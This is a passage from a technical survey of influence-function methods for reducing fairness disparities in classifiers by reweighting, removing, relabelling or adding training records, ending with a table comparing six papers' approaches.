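Li and Liu's method again did about as well as IFFair. On Adult, it reduced the network's gap in false positive rates from 0.113 to 0.021, compared with 0.067 for IFFair, at almost the same accuracy. On COMPAS, the gap was smaller with IFFair, at 0.027 compared with 0.044 for Li and Liu's method. Unlike Li and Liu's method, IFFair needs group labels for the training data.

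### Relabelling and adding records

Reducing weights can only take information away. Richardson, Sattigeri and colleagues (2023), in *Add-Remove-or-Relabel*, note that some organisations forbid deleting or relabelling data, while others have too little data to delete any. They therefore compare several changes based on fairness influence:

- removing records that widen the gap
- duplicating records that narrow it
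- flipping the labels of records that widen it
- finding the nearest record with the opposite label to each record that widens the gap, and duplicating it
- adding new records that should narrow it.

The influence formula relates the effects of removing a record, relabelling it and adding a copy with the opposite label. In a yes-or-no classifier trained with cross-entropy, removing a record has a predicted effect proportional to 1 − q, where q is the probability the classifier gives to the record's current label. Adding a copy with the opposite label moves the parameters in the same direction, with an effect proportional to q. Relabelling does both, so its predicted effect is the sum of the two, with a factor of (1 − q) + q = 1.

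At q = 0.9, relabelling therefore has ten times the predicted effect of removal. At q = 0.1, where the model already predicts a different label, it has only 1.1 times the effect. This may be why Li and Liu found that flipping labels could change the loss more than reweighting did. The extra effect is greatest for labels to which the model assigns high probability, and those are often correct, so someone who ranks records by the effect of relabelling could put false labels on many correctly labelled records.

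Richardson and colleagues tested these changes with logistic regression and exact Hessians on Adult, COMPAS and the records of more than 20,000 law students. Removing records worked best overall, though the ranking depended on the data set and the measure. As they removed more of the records that widened the disparity, the disparity fell, while accuracy dropped slowly at first and then quickly.

To decide how many records to change, they rank the scores and find the knee, the point where the curve of average influence bends most sharply. This method came close to the best result and changed fewer records than using a fixed percentage did.

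They also compared a single round of changes with repeated rounds, recomputing the scores after each retraining. A single round often needed fewer changes and kept more accuracy, but it brought the final disparity close to zero less reliably. With repeated rounds, the scores always describe the current model, but each round requires another training run.

New records have no influence scores, because the model never trained on them. Richardson and colleagues trained a gradient-boosting model, which combines many small decision trees, on the existing records to predict influence scores, then used it to choose which new records to add. This reduced disparities across the data sets. They also tried a method that needs only the model's outputs, which would suit an outside auditor, but it did not consistently help.

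### Changing a person's label, features or group

Yao and Liu score altered versions of records, replace the highest-scoring records with their altered versions, and retrain the model. They tested this on artificial data, COMPAS, Adult and CelebA, repeating each training run ten times. All three disparities they measured fell substantially.

Changing labels worked well on the real data but not on the artificial data, which had correct labels. When Yao and Liu added errors to those correct labels, changing labels became more effective. This supports their view that wrong labels cause some of the disparity in the real data, but doesn't prove it, because changing labels can also narrow a gap by offsetting another cause, such as a feature that predicts less well for one group.

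Yao and Liu ran a more direct test by flipping labels in the Adult dataset at different rates for each group, which widened the gap. The highest-scoring records included far more flipped labels than a random selection, and correcting them reduced the disparity. The method also found records in which an attacker had changed both the label and the recorded race.

Changing a record's group helped in most cases, especially for demographic parity. In one test, Yao and Liu increased the number of high-earning men in the Adult dataset by 200%. Nearly all the records then selected by score belonged to men, and converting them into estimated records of women improved fairness. But the original model labels the converted records, so those labels may repeat some of the bias the correction is meant to remove. Yao and Liu also do not claim that their estimates of a person's other features capture real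 causes.

The corrected models were about as accurate on COMPAS as models trained with an established method that adds fairness constraints during training. Yao and Liu say it can be hard to work out how many records to change.

### Checking a single decision by retraining

A group disparity provides little evidence about whether biased data affected a particular person. Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026), in *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, look for a small set of training labels that would change the model's decision about one person if they were flipped. Trying every combination is impossible, since there are about 2.7 × 10³³ ways to choose 10 labels from 10,000.

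Their method ranks the labels in two ways. The first replaces the network with linear regression, whose prediction for a person with features x is

Σ z_i y_i, where z = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ

X holds the features of the training records and y_i is the label of record i. Flipping a label from 0 to 1 changes the prediction by exactly z_i. This is an influence calculation on a simpler model, because XᵀX is the Hessian of the squared loss, up to a constant factor. The second ranking places training records higher if they activate the same network units as the person's record.

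Kim and colleagues combine the rankings, flip the top-ranked label and retrain. If the decision stays the same, they flip the top two labels and retrain, continuing up to a set limit. They tested feedforward networks on more than 1,100 people from seven data sets and found that flipping a few labels was often enough. They report that influence functions computed on the network itself were less effective and too slow for this purpose.

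A changed decision shows that the outcome depended on those labels, but not that the labels were wrong. For someone close to the threshold, training with a different random seed might also change the decision. Retraining on the original labels with several seeds would show how often that happens.

### Comparing the methods

None of these six papers retrained a language model. Yang and colleagues came closest with their RoBERTa experiment, but they did not measure a gap between groups. The largest network in the table, ResNet-50, has about 25 million parameters.

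| Method | Group labels needed | Solver | Retraining | Largest network tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Liu | Validation set | Explicit inverse Hessian | Once for each setting tried | Two-layer network, last layer only |
| FairIF, Wang and colleagues | Validation set | LiSSA | Once for each setting tried | ResNet-50 |
| *IFFair* | Training set | Inverse Hessian, last layer only for networks | Once for each setting tried | Small fully connected network |
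| Richardson and colleagues | Evaluation set | Exact Hessian | One or more rounds | Logistic regression |
| Yao and Liu | Validation set, and training set to change a group | LiSSA | Once for each number of records changed | Classifier for CelebA photographs |
| Kim and colleagues | Only to restrict which labels can change | Linear regression in place of the network | Once for each extra label flipped | Feedforward network |
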